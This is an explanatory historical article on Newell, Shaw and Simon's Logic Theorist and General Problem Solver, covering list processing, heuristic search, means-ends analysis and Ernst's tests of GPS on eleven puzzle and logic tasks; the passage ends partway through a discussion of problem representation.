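# The General Problem Solver and the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis

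## What did Newell and Simon set out to build?

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was a computer program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. They wanted it to solve many kinds of problem by one method, roughly as people do. Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. The hypothesis is, in outline, that manipulating symbols is both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence. A symbol here is a physical pattern, such as a group of bits in a computer's memory, that can be part of a larger expression and stand for something else.

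The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis grew out of programs such as GPS. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the printed version of the lecture, called it "an empirical generalization and not a theorem". Their evidence was twenty years of such programs, which did intelligent things by manipulating symbols, and psychological studies that compared the programs with people. An earlier program, the Logic Theorist of 1956, already had many of the ingredients of GPS, and most of the reasons for building GPS go back to it.

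### RAND and Carnegie

Newell studied physics at Stanford, spent a year on graduate mathematics at Princeton, and left for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, describe the laboratory where Newell worked as a full-scale mock-up of an air defence station, in which crews had to decide whether to send up planes to investigate radar sightings. The researchers recorded the crews' telephone calls to study how they reached decisions. The researchers had no real radar to show the crews, so Newell and Shaw, an actuary turned systems programmer, got an IBM calculator to print simulated radar maps as pictures made of characters. Newell and Shaw learned from this work that a computer could process symbols as well as numbers, and Simon learned the same from seeing the maps.

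Simon came to the laboratory as a consultant in early 1952. A political scientist by training, he taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University) in Pittsburgh. In the summer of 1954, on a drive to watch some air exercises, he and Newell talked at length about simulating the airmen's decisions on a computer. They did nothing with the idea until that November, when Newell heard Oliver Selfridge describe a pattern-recognition program being developed at MIT. Newell, who later called this a conversion experience, immediately started on a chess program. In the spring of 1955 he moved to Carnegie to finish a doctorate and work with Simon. Shaw stayed in California with the computer, and the other two kept in touch with him by telephone, teletype and travel.

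The military funded the work for a long time. In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon credited a grant from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, monitored by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and support from the National Institute of Mental Health.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon brought to the partnership a theory of how people in organisations decide. Economists usually assumed that people know their alternatives and where each would lead, and calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a RAND paper, Simon (1953) instead proposed a model for creatures with limited computational ability. In the version published in an economics journal in 1955, he wrote that there was no evidence that people perform, or could perform, the calculations economists assumed in choices of any complexity.

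Simon's example is a person selling a house. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and counts anything above it as satisfactory. An economist will object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, so a rational seller should care about the difference. Simon's first answer was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to take or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then can't compare all the offers and pick the best, so he needs a threshold and a rule for stopping. Simon called this "satisficing", and his wider view became known as bounded rationality. He won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for research on decision-making within organisations, according to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*.

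The idea applies almost unchanged to a machine with a small memory and little time. The machine generates a possibility, tests whether it will do, and stops at the first one that passes. Simon had made this connection early. An appendix to one of his RAND reports of 1952–53 sketched a chess program that would search by rules of thumb.

### Symbols, lists and addresses

A computer's memory holds patterns of ones and zeros, and what a pattern represents depends on how a program uses it. The pattern 1000001 represents the number 65 if a program adds it to another pattern, and a letter if the program sends it to a printer that types "A" on receiving it. It can also be the name of a rule, if a program looks it up in a table to find which rule to carry out next.

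In the mid-1950s most computer specialists thought of computers as machines for calculating with numbers. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that they measured a computation by how many multiplications it needed, and that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) were proud of having none in their programs. The specialists said that everything, even instructions, could be encoded as numbers, while the AI researchers said that everything, even numbers, could be encoded as symbols. Newell, who warned readers that he was a partisan in this history, thought the numerical view was a serious obstacle to believing that computers could be intelligent. The two views are compatible as descriptions of how a computer works, but the two sides disagreed about which operations to build programs from.

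Reasoning programs needed operations that arithmetic did not supply. A program looking for a proof produces formulas whose length nobody can predict, keeps a few and throws the rest away. It cannot easily do this in a fixed block of memory laid out in advance. Newell, Shaw and Simon's solution was list processing, which they developed in a series of programming languages called the Information Processing Languages, or IPL. In its simplest form, each cell of a list holds an item and the address of the next cell, and the item may itself be the address of another list. The formula "p implies (q or r)" could look like this:

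| Cell | Item | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | implies | 101 |
| 101 | p | 102 |
| 102 | 200 | end |
| 200 | or | 201 |
| 201 | q | 202 |
| 202 | r | end |

The item in cell 102 is 200, the address where the list for "q or r" begins. To replace "q or r" with a longer formula, a program builds the new formula wherever there is room and writes its address into cell 102, without moving anything else. If "q or r" occurs in ten formulas, each of them can hold the address 200, so the machine stores the subformula only once.

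The entry 200 is a pattern that stands for something else and gives the program access to it. Newell and Simon later called this relation designation and credited list processing with supplying the first working model of it. In the early days, colleagues would ask which list finally held the data, and they found it strange that there were only symbols leading to other symbols.

*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) uses the original reports to trace how the languages fitted this idea into very small machines. The first version, later named IPL-I, was a notation for an imaginary machine, and only people, not computers, executed it in the 1950s. IPL-II ran on the JOHNNIAC, RAND's own computer, and packed each pair of addresses into a single word of memory. The JOHNNIAC had 4,096 words of fast memory and performed about 15,000 operations a second. IPL-III used too much of that memory,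 and its makers soon dropped it. IPL-V, which first ran in 1958, was the only version they released to the public. By then John McCarthy at MIT had adopted IPL-II's list processing for his own language, Lisp, which became the standard language for AI research.

### The arithmetic of search

Finding a proof or a chess move means choosing among sequences of steps. These sequences form a search tree, in which the starting situation branches into one new situation for each possible step, and each of those branches in the same way. If every step offers B choices, the tree has B^D paths after D steps. With 10 choices per step, there are a million paths after six steps and ten million after seven, so a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

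Simon had quantified this for chess in the 1955 paper. He estimated that the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) from a position in the middle of a game can be played in about 10^24 legal ways, or about 32 choices per move. The JOHNNIAC would have needed about two trillion years to spend a single operation on each. Simon then tried a search like the house seller's on two such positions. He picked a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, looked at the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if one of them spoiled it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. Two positions are a small sample, but the gap is 22 orders of magnitude, so the exact figures hardly matter.

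A rule of this kind is called a heuristic. It guides the search toward likely solutions without guaranteeing one. If a heuristic picks the three most promising of ten choices at every step, the tree of a million paths shrinks to 3^6, or 729. But the rule may discard the branch that holds the only solution. Many computer scientists thought this risk too great. By Newell's account, they held that a good program was an algorithm, a procedure guaranteed to solve its problem, and that a programmer who could not supply one had not analysed the problem well enough. For a while, "heuristic programming" was a name for the whole of AI.

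### The Logic Theorist

Chess was too big for the computer memories of 1955, so the three looked for something simpler. They considered geometry but gave it up because the program would have had to handle diagrams. They settled on symbolic logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logical axioms. Their target was its second chapter, a long series of theorems about "not", "or" and "implies".

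The first theorem in the series is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". It was also the first that the JOHNNIAC proved, on 9 August 1956. The proof starts from the axiom "(p or p) implies p". Replacing p with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is another way to write "p implies not-p", and the theorem follows.

When substitution alone failed, the program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. To prove q, it looked for a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and took p as a new goal, a method called detachment. To prove "p implies r", it could look for a known theorem "p implies q" and take "q implies r" as the new goal, a method called chaining. Each new goal was a branch of the search tree. The program saved time by growing only the branches that some known theorem connected to the goal, instead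 of deriving every consequence of the axioms. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, estimated that the main exhaustive method they could devise would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

People carried out the program by hand before a machine ran it. Simon worked through it on 15 December 1955. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprints a recollection that, the following month, he gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students and gave each a card, so that each person acted as one subroutine or one piece of memory.

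On the JOHNNIAC, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. About half of the proofs took under a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. For one later theorem, it found a shorter proof than the one Whitehead and Russell had published. Simon showed the proof to Russell, who was delighted.

The program's performance depended heavily on what it had in memory. With the earlier results available, it proved theorem 2.12 ("p implies not-not-p") in about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed, but it succeeded in fifteen minutes when the experimenters added one earlier theorem, 2.03, as a hint. Newell and colleagues compared this to human students, who also do better when problems come in a helpful order. Part of the credit for the program's success therefore belongs to Whitehead and Russell, who had arranged the theorems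 so that each prepares for the next. Accounts differ on which earlier theorems the program could use. In 1958 its makers wrote that it stored each theorem once it had proved it. Moews and Shrager take the first full report, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), to mean that the program could use all the earlier theorems in the book, whether or not it had proved them, which would make its score of 38 somewhat easier to reach.

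The early 1956 version, which the Simon family acted out, apparently did not run on a computer until seventy years later. Moews transcribed the printed listing of some 300 instructions, wrote an interpreter for it, and got proofs of 40 of the 52 theorems, with all earlier theorems available for each proof. Moews first had to fix the substitution routine, which could loop forever as printed, and rewrite parts of the chaining method. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the design worked than of how well the printed program did. The original also had no instructions for printing a proof, so it could only report that it had found one.

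Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their theorem-proving program as part of a larger project. The abstract of the 1956 RAND report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, describes a plan to build "a substantial variety" of complex information-processing systems and study them empirically. By 1958 they were presenting the program as a theory of human thinking, arguing that a program explains a piece of behaviour if it produces that behaviour step by step. They conceded that they had written it to prove theorems, had not fitted it to data from people, and could point only to qualitative similarities. To improve the match, they gave logic problems to human subjects and began changing the program to fit what they observed. One strategy they saw in people and then added was means-ends analysis, which is finding a difference between the present situation and the goal and acting to reduce it.

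The Logic Theorist's other shortcoming was its scope, since all its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic, as Laird and Rosenbloom put it. Many of the group's students went on to write heuristic programs for other single tasks. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted one system that could model human behaviour across many tasks, and in 1957 they started work on GPS.

### Dates, 1955 to 1976

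- **Spring 1955:** Newell moves to Carnegie, and he, Shaw and Simon begin to work as a team.
- **December 1955:** Simon carries out the Logic Theorist by hand.
- **Summer 1956:** Newell and Simon present it at the Dartmouth workshop, for which McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence". In August the JOHNNIAC produces its first proof.
- **February 1957:** The results on *Principia* appear in print. Work on GPS begins the same year.
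- **1958:** IPL-V runs for the first time, and McCarthy develops Lisp.
- **1959:** Newell, Shaw and Simon publish their report on GPS.
- **1961:** Newell leaves RAND for good and becomes a professor at Carnegie.
- **1972:** Newell and Simon bring their studies of people and programs together in the book *Human Problem Solving*.
- **20 October 1975:** They receive the Turing Award in Minneapolis.
- **March 1976:** Their lecture appears in print, with the physical symbol system hypothesis in it.

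## How did the General Problem Solver work?

The Logic Theorist found its subgoals by searching its stock of theorems for ones that led to the formula it had to prove. GPS found its subgoals by comparing its current situation with the one it had to reach, picking a difference, and looking for an action that reduces differences of that kind. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the program in June 1959 at a Unesco conference in Paris, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month.

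GPS used means-ends analysis, the strategy that the group had noticed in people solving logic problems. Their everyday example is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't work without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent telephones them.

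Newell, Shaw and Simon stated the assumptions behind the strategy. Differences between what one has and what one wants must be detectable. Each available action must change some features and leave others alone, because otherwise nobody could say what the action is good for. Some differences must also be harder to remove than others. The program works on the harder ones first, even if doing so creates easier ones.

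### Objects, operators and differences

In GPS, an object is any situation the program can represent, such as a formula or a chess position. An operator is a move that turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. Newell and Simon later used "problem space" to mean the situations a solver can represent and the moves between them. A difference is a name for one way two objects fail to match, such as having the same parts in a different order.

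To use GPS on a task, a person had to supply the objects, the operators, a list of differences and a routine for detecting them. They also had to rank the differences from hard to easy and fill in a table of connections, which listed the operators relevant to reducing each difference. GPS supplied the types of goal, the methods for reaching them, a procedure for lining up two objects part by part, and the record of what it had already tried. The Paris paper describes this division in terms of grammar, with common nouns such as "object" and "operator" belonging to GPS and proper nouns such as "Object #34" belonging to the task.

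In logic, the objects are formulas, and the operators are twelve rules for rewriting them. This table lists the differences by their 1959 ranking, hardest first, with some of the rules that affect each.

| Difference | Example | Some relevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| A letter occurs in only one expression | "P or P", "P or Q" | R8 keeps one half of an "and" and drops the other. R9 turns A into "A or X", where X is any expression. |
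| A letter occurs more often in one expression | "P or P", "P" | R3 turns "A or A" into A. |
| Sign | "Q", "not-Q" | R2 turns "A implies B" into "not-B implies not-A". |
| Connective | "P implies Q", "P or Q" | R5 turns "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)". R6 turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B". |
| Grouping | "P or (Q or R)", "(P or Q) or R" | R4 moves the brackets. |
| Position | "P and Q", "Q and P" | R1 swaps the halves of an "and" or an "or". |

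A difference between two whole expressions always ranks as harder than a difference between parts of them.

Each difference is a symbol with no information attached. A comparison routine produces the symbol, and GPS uses it to look up a row of the table. The information about what each rule is good for is therefore in the table, which people filled in. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought GPS could fairly easily work out the entries itself by comparing the two sides of each rule. For instance, the two sides of R1 have the same letters in opposite orders, so R1 must be relevant to position.

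### Three types of goal

The first type of goal is to transform object A into object B. GPS compares the two objects and, if they differ, sets up two subgoals. The first is to reduce the difference, which produces a changed object A', and the second is to transform A' into B.

To reduce a difference D between A and B, the program looks up D in the table of connections and sets up the goal of applying one of the operators listed there to A. This should produce an object that no longer differs from B in that respect, but the operator may fail to remove the difference or may introduce others.

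To apply an operator Q to A, the program compares A with Q's input form, the pattern an object must fit before Q can work on it. If A fits, Q produces its output. If not, the program treats the mismatch as a difference and tries to reduce it before applying Q again. In the nursery-school example, the dead battery is such a mismatch.

Rapaport (2001), in *G.P.S*, drew the recursion as a tree. In pseudocode, with the program's main tests added, it looks like this:

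```
TRANSFORM A into B
    compare A with B
    if they match: succeed
    D = the hardest difference found
    A' = REDUCE D between A and B
    TRANSFORM A' into B

REDUCE D between A and B
    if D is no easier than the difference in the
       earlier goal that led to this one: fail
    for each operator Q listed for D in the table of connections
        if Q passes the feasibility test
            A' = APPLY Q to A
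            if that succeeded: return A'
    fail

APPLY Q to A
    compare A with the input form of Q
    if they match: return the output of Q
    D = the hardest difference found
    A'' = REDUCE D between A and the input form of Q
    return APPLY Q to A''
```

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes the tests in detail. The feasibility test quickly checks an operator before the program sets up a goal to apply it. In logic, the test requires, among other things, that the rule and the expression have the same main connective, the one that joins the largest parts. GPS can run without this test, but it then wastes effort on rules that do not fit.

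The other test determines whether a subgoal is worth trying. The program compares the subgoal's difference with that of an earlier goal, either one above it in the tree or one whose result it builds on, and proceeds only if the new difference is easier. Newell reasoned that a subgoal should be easier than the problem above it because it solves only part of that problem. If the program also works from hard differences to easy ones, each difference should be easier than the last. The test is a heuristic and can reject a subgoal that the solution needs.

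Some differences never become goals. If the program finds a variable in a rule opposite an expression, it substitutes the expression for the variable at once. If it finds the letter P opposite the letter Q, it stops the comparison, because no rule turns one letter into another. The program also checks each new goal against those it already has, to avoid solving the same problem twice.

### A logic problem in ten goals

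Newell's guide follows the program through one short problem. The starting formula, L1, is "R and (not-P implies Q)", which means that R is true and that Q is true if P is false. The target, L0, is "(Q or P) and R", which means that at least one of Q and P is true, and so is R. The two are equivalent, and the program has to turn L1 into L0 using the rules. It used 35,592 cycles of its programming language, mostly on converting its inputs, before it started on the first goal.

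| Goal | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform L1 into L0 | Finds a position difference: R is on the left in L1 and on the right in L0 |
| 2 | Reduce the position difference between L1 and L0 | Rejects the "or" form of R1 and selects the "and" form |
| 3 | Apply R1 to L1 | Produces L2, "(not-P implies Q) and R" |
| 4 | Transform L2 into L0 | Finds a connective difference in the left part: "implies" against "or" |
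| 5 | Reduce the connective difference in the left part | Selects R6 |
| 6 | Apply R6 to the left part of L2 | Produces L3, "(P or Q) and R" |
| 7 | Transform L3 into L0 | Finds a position difference in the left part |
| 8 | Reduce the position difference in the left part | Selects the "or" form of R1 |
| 9 | Apply R1 to the left part of L3 | Produces L4, "(Q or P) and R" |
| 10 | Transform L4 into L0 | Finds no difference |

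At Goal 1, the program first compares the whole expressions. Both have "and" as their main connective, neither has a "not" in front, and each contains P, Q and R once. They differ only in arrangement. The table of connections leads the program to R1, which says that order makes no difference in an "and" or an "or". The program stores R1 as two operators and first tests the one that turns "A or B" into "B or A". This operator fails the feasibility test because the main connective of L1 is "and". The other operator, which turns "A and B" into "B and A", fits, with R as A and "not-P implies Q" as B.

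R6 restates the definition of "implies" from *Principia* as a rewrite rule. At Goal 6, A is "not-P", so the rule gives "not-not-P or Q". The two negations cancel, leaving "P or Q".

The program tested Goals 5 and 8 for difficulty before trying them. Goal 5 passed because it concerned a difference in one part of the expression, which counts as easier than the difference in the whole expression at Goal 2. Goal 8 passed because it concerned the same part as Goal 5, and a difference in position counts as easier than a difference in connective. When Goal 10 succeeded, so did Goals 7, 4 and 1, because only their remaining steps had been left to complete.

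Newell pointed out that the example leaves out a lot, since every operator the program applied worked the first time and the program rejected no goals. In the Paris paper, the same problem takes sixteen goals. Four of the six extra goals are comparisons between an expression and a rule's input form, which GPS-2-2 made without setting up a goal. The other two belong to a false start. To change "implies" into "or", the 1959 version first tried R5, which replaces "A or B" with a denial that both are false. But R5 needs an "or", and the left part of L2 has an "implies". The program therefore set up the goal of reducing a connective difference so that it could apply a rule meant to reduce one. It rejected this goal as no easier than the one it came from and moved on to R6. Without the rejection, it could have repeated this loop indefinitely. The feasibility test of 1963 would have ruled out R5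 sooner, because the rule's main connective does not match that of the left part of L2.

Rules with two inputs take more goals to apply. R12 combines "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", and applying it to "P implies Q" takes six goals. GPS-2-2 matches "P implies Q" to the first input and treats what remains as a new rule, which needs only an input of the form "Q implies C". It then searches the expressions it has already derived, chooses "Q implies R" if it is there, and produces "P implies R".

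### When an attempt fails

The pseudocode stops when it runs out of operators, but GPS-2-2 had several ways to continue. It could repeat a method with another operator. It could go back to a subgoal that had already succeeded and look for a different result, which might be a better starting point for the next step. For the original problem, it could also start again from another expression it had already derived.

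If none of these worked, the program tried an untried or unfinished goal from anywhere in the tree, including subgoals it had rejected, regardless of why it had dropped them. Newell described the result as a series of episodes, each running until the tests and the limits on effort and depth stopped it. The program went through the options in a more or less fixed order, which Newell attributed to "the crudity of the ideas about how to handle the top decisions".

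To do all this, GPS had to store its goals. Each goal took up 100 to 150 words of memory, and the program never erased any. The 16,000 words of working space could hold little more than a hundred goals with their expressions, so the program moved goals to auxiliary storage when space ran short.

### How subgoals save work

With ten choices at each step, a search for a six-step solution has a million paths to examine. If a situation halfway along a solution is known, the solver can search for a three-step path to it and another from there to the goal, which makes 10^3 + 10^3, or 2,000, paths. If every situation along the way is known, it needs only six one-step searches, or 60 paths.

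In general, splitting a search of B^D paths into k equal parts reduces it to k × B^(D/k) paths. Splitting it into single steps leaves B × D, which grows linearly with the length of the solution instead of exponentially. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that programs that solve a problem at several levels of detail can reduce the search from exponential to linear, and identifies a set of assumptions sufficient for this.

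The arithmetic assumes that the solver has been given the halfway situation, but GPS had only one requirement for the next situation, which was that the chosen difference be gone. Many situations may meet that requirement without leading to the goal. If the solver has to guess halfway points, each wrong guess can add another 2,000 paths to the search, so 500 wrong guesses can take as much work as trying every path. The table of connections and the ranking of differences are useful to the extent that they keep the number of wrong guesses small.

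The second half of the solution must also not undo the first half. When GPS changed the connective at Goal 6, R stayed on the right, where Goal 3 had put it. If R6 had moved R back, the program would have had to start again. A task therefore suits GPS if someone can rank its differences so that removing the easy ones does not bring back the hard ones. Rubik's Cube is a well-known case where this fails if each subgoal is to put one more piece in place, because the known methods for solving it disturb pieces already in place.

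Means-ends analysis also looks only one step ahead. To make up for this, Newell, Shaw and Simon designed a planning method that solves a simplified version of the problem first. In logic, the simplified version leaves out connectives, negations and the order of the letters. In their example, the task is to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not (not-Q and P)". The simplified task is to turn (PR)(QR) into (PQ). One plan is to use R8 twice to extract (PR) and (QR), then R12 to combine them into (PQ).

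The program then has to carry out the plan on the full formulas and fill in the steps that the simplification left out. For example, R12 fits only after R2 has turned "not-R implies Q" into "not-Q implies R". The printed solution has 25 goals and includes a failed first plan. That plan used R11, which infers B from "A implies B" and A, but the program could not carry it out on the full formulas. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought the method very powerful, even allowing for time wasted on such plans, because several short searches take much less work than one long one. The methods in Newell's 1963 guide do not include this method.

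### The core and the task

Unlike the Logic Theorist, GPS kept its methods separate from the facts about a task, and Newell, Shaw and Simon justified calling it "general" on these grounds. GPS is often credited as the first program to make this separation.

The first version, GPS-1, ran on the JOHNNIAC and soon outgrew its memory. The group rewrote it in IPL-V for the larger IBM 704, 709 and 7090 computers as GPS-2-1, which did almost exactly the same things. GPS-2-2 was a modest reorganisation of that program, and by February 1963 there were two further versions. Newell gave approximate figures for how GPS-2-2 used the memory:

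| Part | Words of memory |
|---|---|
| Core: goals, methods and matching | 4,700 |
| Logic | 2,100 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 900 |
| Input, output and monitoring | 1,100 |
| IPL-V, with additions | 7,200 |
| Working space | 16,000 |

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. The objects are lists of who is on each side, and the operators move a boatload of people across the river.

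The core contained no facts about logic or rivers. Each task had a list that named its operators, table of connections, comparison routine and so on. To change tasks, the program cleared a fixed set of memory cells and filled them from the new list. When a method in the core needed to compare two objects, it ran whichever routine was in the comparison cell.

The core made up about 70 per cent of the code and data that GPS-2-2 needed to solve logic problems, and 84 per cent for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, excluding IPL-V and the input and output routines. The group could therefore reuse most of the program, but these shares are a poor measure of where its problem-solving ability came from. The differences, their ranking and the table of connections, which steer the search, were all in the smaller portion that people wrote for each task. The core was also not completely separate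 from the tasks, since one of its two top-level routines had only ever run on missionaries and cannibals, although its design was fairly general.

The Paris paper offered trigonometry as evidence that the same methods work on another subject. It showed GPS proving that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 in 33 goals, with six of the differences used for logic reduced to four. According to Newell, however, people had simulated this task by hand in detail, but as of 1963 nobody had run it on GPS. The only complete tasks in GPS-2-2 were logic and the river puzzle, though a later version worked on eleven tasks.

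Newell used trigonometry to show what adding a task would involve. The programmer could at first reuse the comparison routine and the feasibility test from logic. The programmer would have to write new routines to read and print trigonometric expressions, as well as the operators, the ranking and the table of connections. One operator, which simplifies expressions by rules such as x + 0 = x, had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. Sums with any number of terms were harder to handle, because the program's rules assumed a fixed number of parts. Adding the task still required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works".

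Trigonometry was also a favourable choice. Newell called it "almost guaranteed to be easy" because it is so similar to logic. He expected chess to be much harder to represent in a way that suited GPS's methods, and the programmer would have to find that representation before the program could start.

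## How general did the program prove to be?

By the mid-1960s GPS had worked on only three kinds of task, despite its name. George Ernst, a doctoral student at Carnegie, tried to find out how many more it could handle. Ernst and Newell presented the work at a computer conference in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967), and a revision of Ernst's 1966 thesis became the book *GPS* (1969).

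GPS's developers kept its basic methods fixed and expanded the language in which a person could describe a task to it. Writing a special method for each new task would have increased the number of tasks GPS could handle without showing much about its generality.

### What the methods demanded

Newell set out the reasoning in "On the Representations of Problems", an essay in Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review*. Any program that solves problems by search has to apply operators and recognise a solution. The methods of GPS also required a task description to meet five further conditions, such as allowing the program to extract differences and find the operators relevant to each.

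A program with only the two basic requirements could accept many tasks, but Newell thought it would not be very good at them. If it had many more requirements, people might be unable to describe a task in a way that let the program extract everything it needed. Ernst kept the requirements fixed and extended the program's internal processes until each new task met them all.

Integration illustrates the difficulty. The task was to get from the integral of t·e^(t²) to e^(t²)/2. Earlier versions of GPS needed the target expression in advance, but in integration that expression is the answer. The natural goal is "any expression with no integral sign". A yes-or-no test for integral signs would detect success, but it would not give the program a difference to reduce along the way. Ernst therefore let people state a goal as a description, and wrote processes that compared expressions with the description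 to produce a difference.

The river puzzle needed a new kind of operator. Moving people in a boat does not fit the format of the logic rules, which turn one pattern into another. Newell's 1963 version had used a routine written specially for the puzzle. Ernst's version had a general "move" operator with variables, which took x missionaries and y cannibals across the river, with x + y equal to 1 or 2. A table of connections can identify this operator but not the values of x and y, so Ernst had to write processes to choose them.

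Newell's verdict was that these additions "did not increase GPS's problem solving power, but only maintained it" as the range of tasks grew.

### Eleven tasks

Ernst and Newell gave the program these tasks:

| Task | What the program had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move four disks from one peg to another | Solved without a mistake |
| Missionaries and cannibals | Get three of each across a river safely | Solved after loops and restarts |
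| Water jugs | Measure two gallons with a five-gallon and an eight-gallon jug | Solved, more or less by accident |
| Königsberg bridges | Cross each of seven bridges exactly once | Not solved, because no solution exists |
| Integration | Find the integral of expressions such as t·e^(t²) | Solved |
| Predicate calculus | Prove a theorem in the logic of "all" and "some" | Solved |
| Father and sons | Cross a river in a boat that can carry the father alone or both sons | Solved |
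| Monkey and bananas | Get a monkey to fetch a box and climb it to reach some bananas | Solved |
| Three coins | Make three coins match in exactly three moves, turning over two each time | Solved |
| Parsing | Find the grammatical structure of a short sentence | Solved |
| Letter series | Continue a series such as BCBDBE | Solved |

GPS did well, solving ten of the eleven problems, and the one it failed to solve was impossible. But the problems were small, there were only one or two of each kind, and the experimenters chose both the tasks and how to describe them, so the individual runs are more informative than the total score.

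The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and, in this version, four disks of different sizes stacked on one peg. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The program had one difference for each disk, that it was on the wrong peg, and ranked the largest disk as the hardest. That disk can't move until the other three are on the spare peg, so getting them there becomes a subgoal. The program starts that subgoal with the largest of the three and continues in this way down to the smallest disk, which can always move. The shortest solution moves the largest disk once and the others two, four and eight times, for a total of 15 moves. Goldwater's lecture slides on cognitive modelling also break up a three-disk version starting from the largest disk.

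GPS made no mistakes here because the differences suited the puzzle almost perfectly. Once the largest disk is in place, the solver can move all the others without touching it again, and the same is then true of the next largest. Removing the hard differences before the easy ones therefore never brings a hard one back.

Missionaries and cannibals has no ranking like this. The obvious difference is the number of people still on the starting bank, but someone has to row the boat back, so that number has to go up repeatedly. In one of the shortest solutions, which take eleven crossings, the number of people on the far bank after each crossing is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6. Before the sixth crossing, two missionaries and two cannibals are across, and one of each remains behind. If one person rows back alone, the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on one of the banks. The only two legal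 moves are to take back both missionaries, which undoes the fifth crossing, or one missionary and one cannibal. Both moves leave two people across, so a solver that only counts people can't tell which is better, and it may choose the first and repeat itself. GPS got into loops on this puzzle, and had to abandon lines of search and start again from earlier goals before it got everyone across.

The water jug task is worse for difference reduction. The solver may fill a jug from a tap, empty it, or pour one jug into the other, and must end with exactly two gallons in the smaller, five-gallon jug. A four-step solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one, which has room for three more gallons. The small jug holds 0, 5, 0, 5 and then 2 gallons, so its distance from the target is 2, 3, 2, 3 and then 0. By this measure, the solver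 is further from the goal just before the last step than when it started. The last step works because the large jug already holds five gallons, but the goal specifies only the contents of the small jug. The differences that GPS had for this task gave it little guidance, and it found the answer by chance.

The Königsberg task is to find a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges once. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. Every time a walker passes through a piece of land, they use one bridge to arrive and another to leave. Only the places where the walk starts and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but all four pieces of land in Königsberg did. GPS represented the task as positions and crossings, so it could only try routes. It had no way to use the number of bridges at each place or to reason about all routes at once, so it could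 not establish that the task was impossible.

### What the extra range cost

The wider language weakened the program most obviously in logic, the subject for which Newell, Shaw and Simon had first designed it. Ernst and Newell's version could no longer solve many of the logic problems that an earlier version had solved. The earlier version detected differences with a comparison routine written for logic. The new version could use only differences that general processes could compute for any task. These were simpler, so they gave the program a poorer guide to which rule to try next.

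So Newell's statement that the program's power was maintained is true of the fixed list of demands, but it overstates how well the program performed on logic. One program can't establish a general law that range and power trade off against each other, but the list of demands gives a reason to expect one. The more knowledge about a task a method requires, the better it can guide the search, but the fewer tasks can supply that knowledge in a standard form.

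Memory was also an obstacle. A general format for situations wastes memory, and a single chessboard took up about 1,000 locations, so the working space of GPS-2-2 would have held sixteen positions, with no room for goals. Chess, which had started Newell on this work, was not among the eleven tasks.

### Who found the problem space?

People still chose the problem space for every task, and Newell thought this was true of the whole field. He wrote in the Carnegie Institute of Technology review that all the successes of problem-solving programs until then had come from an investigator who picked a task, found a suitable problem space for it and programmed a computer to search that space.

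He showed with a simple game how much the choice can change. Two players take turns to draw from nine blocks numbered 1 to 9, and the first to hold three blocks that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses in disguise. If the numbers are written in a magic square, the winning sets of three are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |

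A program that searches every line of play searches the same tree in tic-tac-toe and number scrabble. But a person can see two crosses in a row at a glance, and has to do arithmetic to notice the same threat among the numbered blocks. Tic-tac-toe also suggests a generalisation to larger boards, while number scrabble suggests one to different sums.

Robert Balzer's work at Carnegie on the "firing squad" problem is a stronger example, because it compares a person with a program. A long line of identical soldiers must fire simultaneously after the soldier at the end gives a signal, but each can communicate only with his neighbours. Each soldier is a simple machine with a fixed number of states, however long the line is, so the soldiers can't count off. The problem is to find rules that get the line to fire in the shortest possible time.

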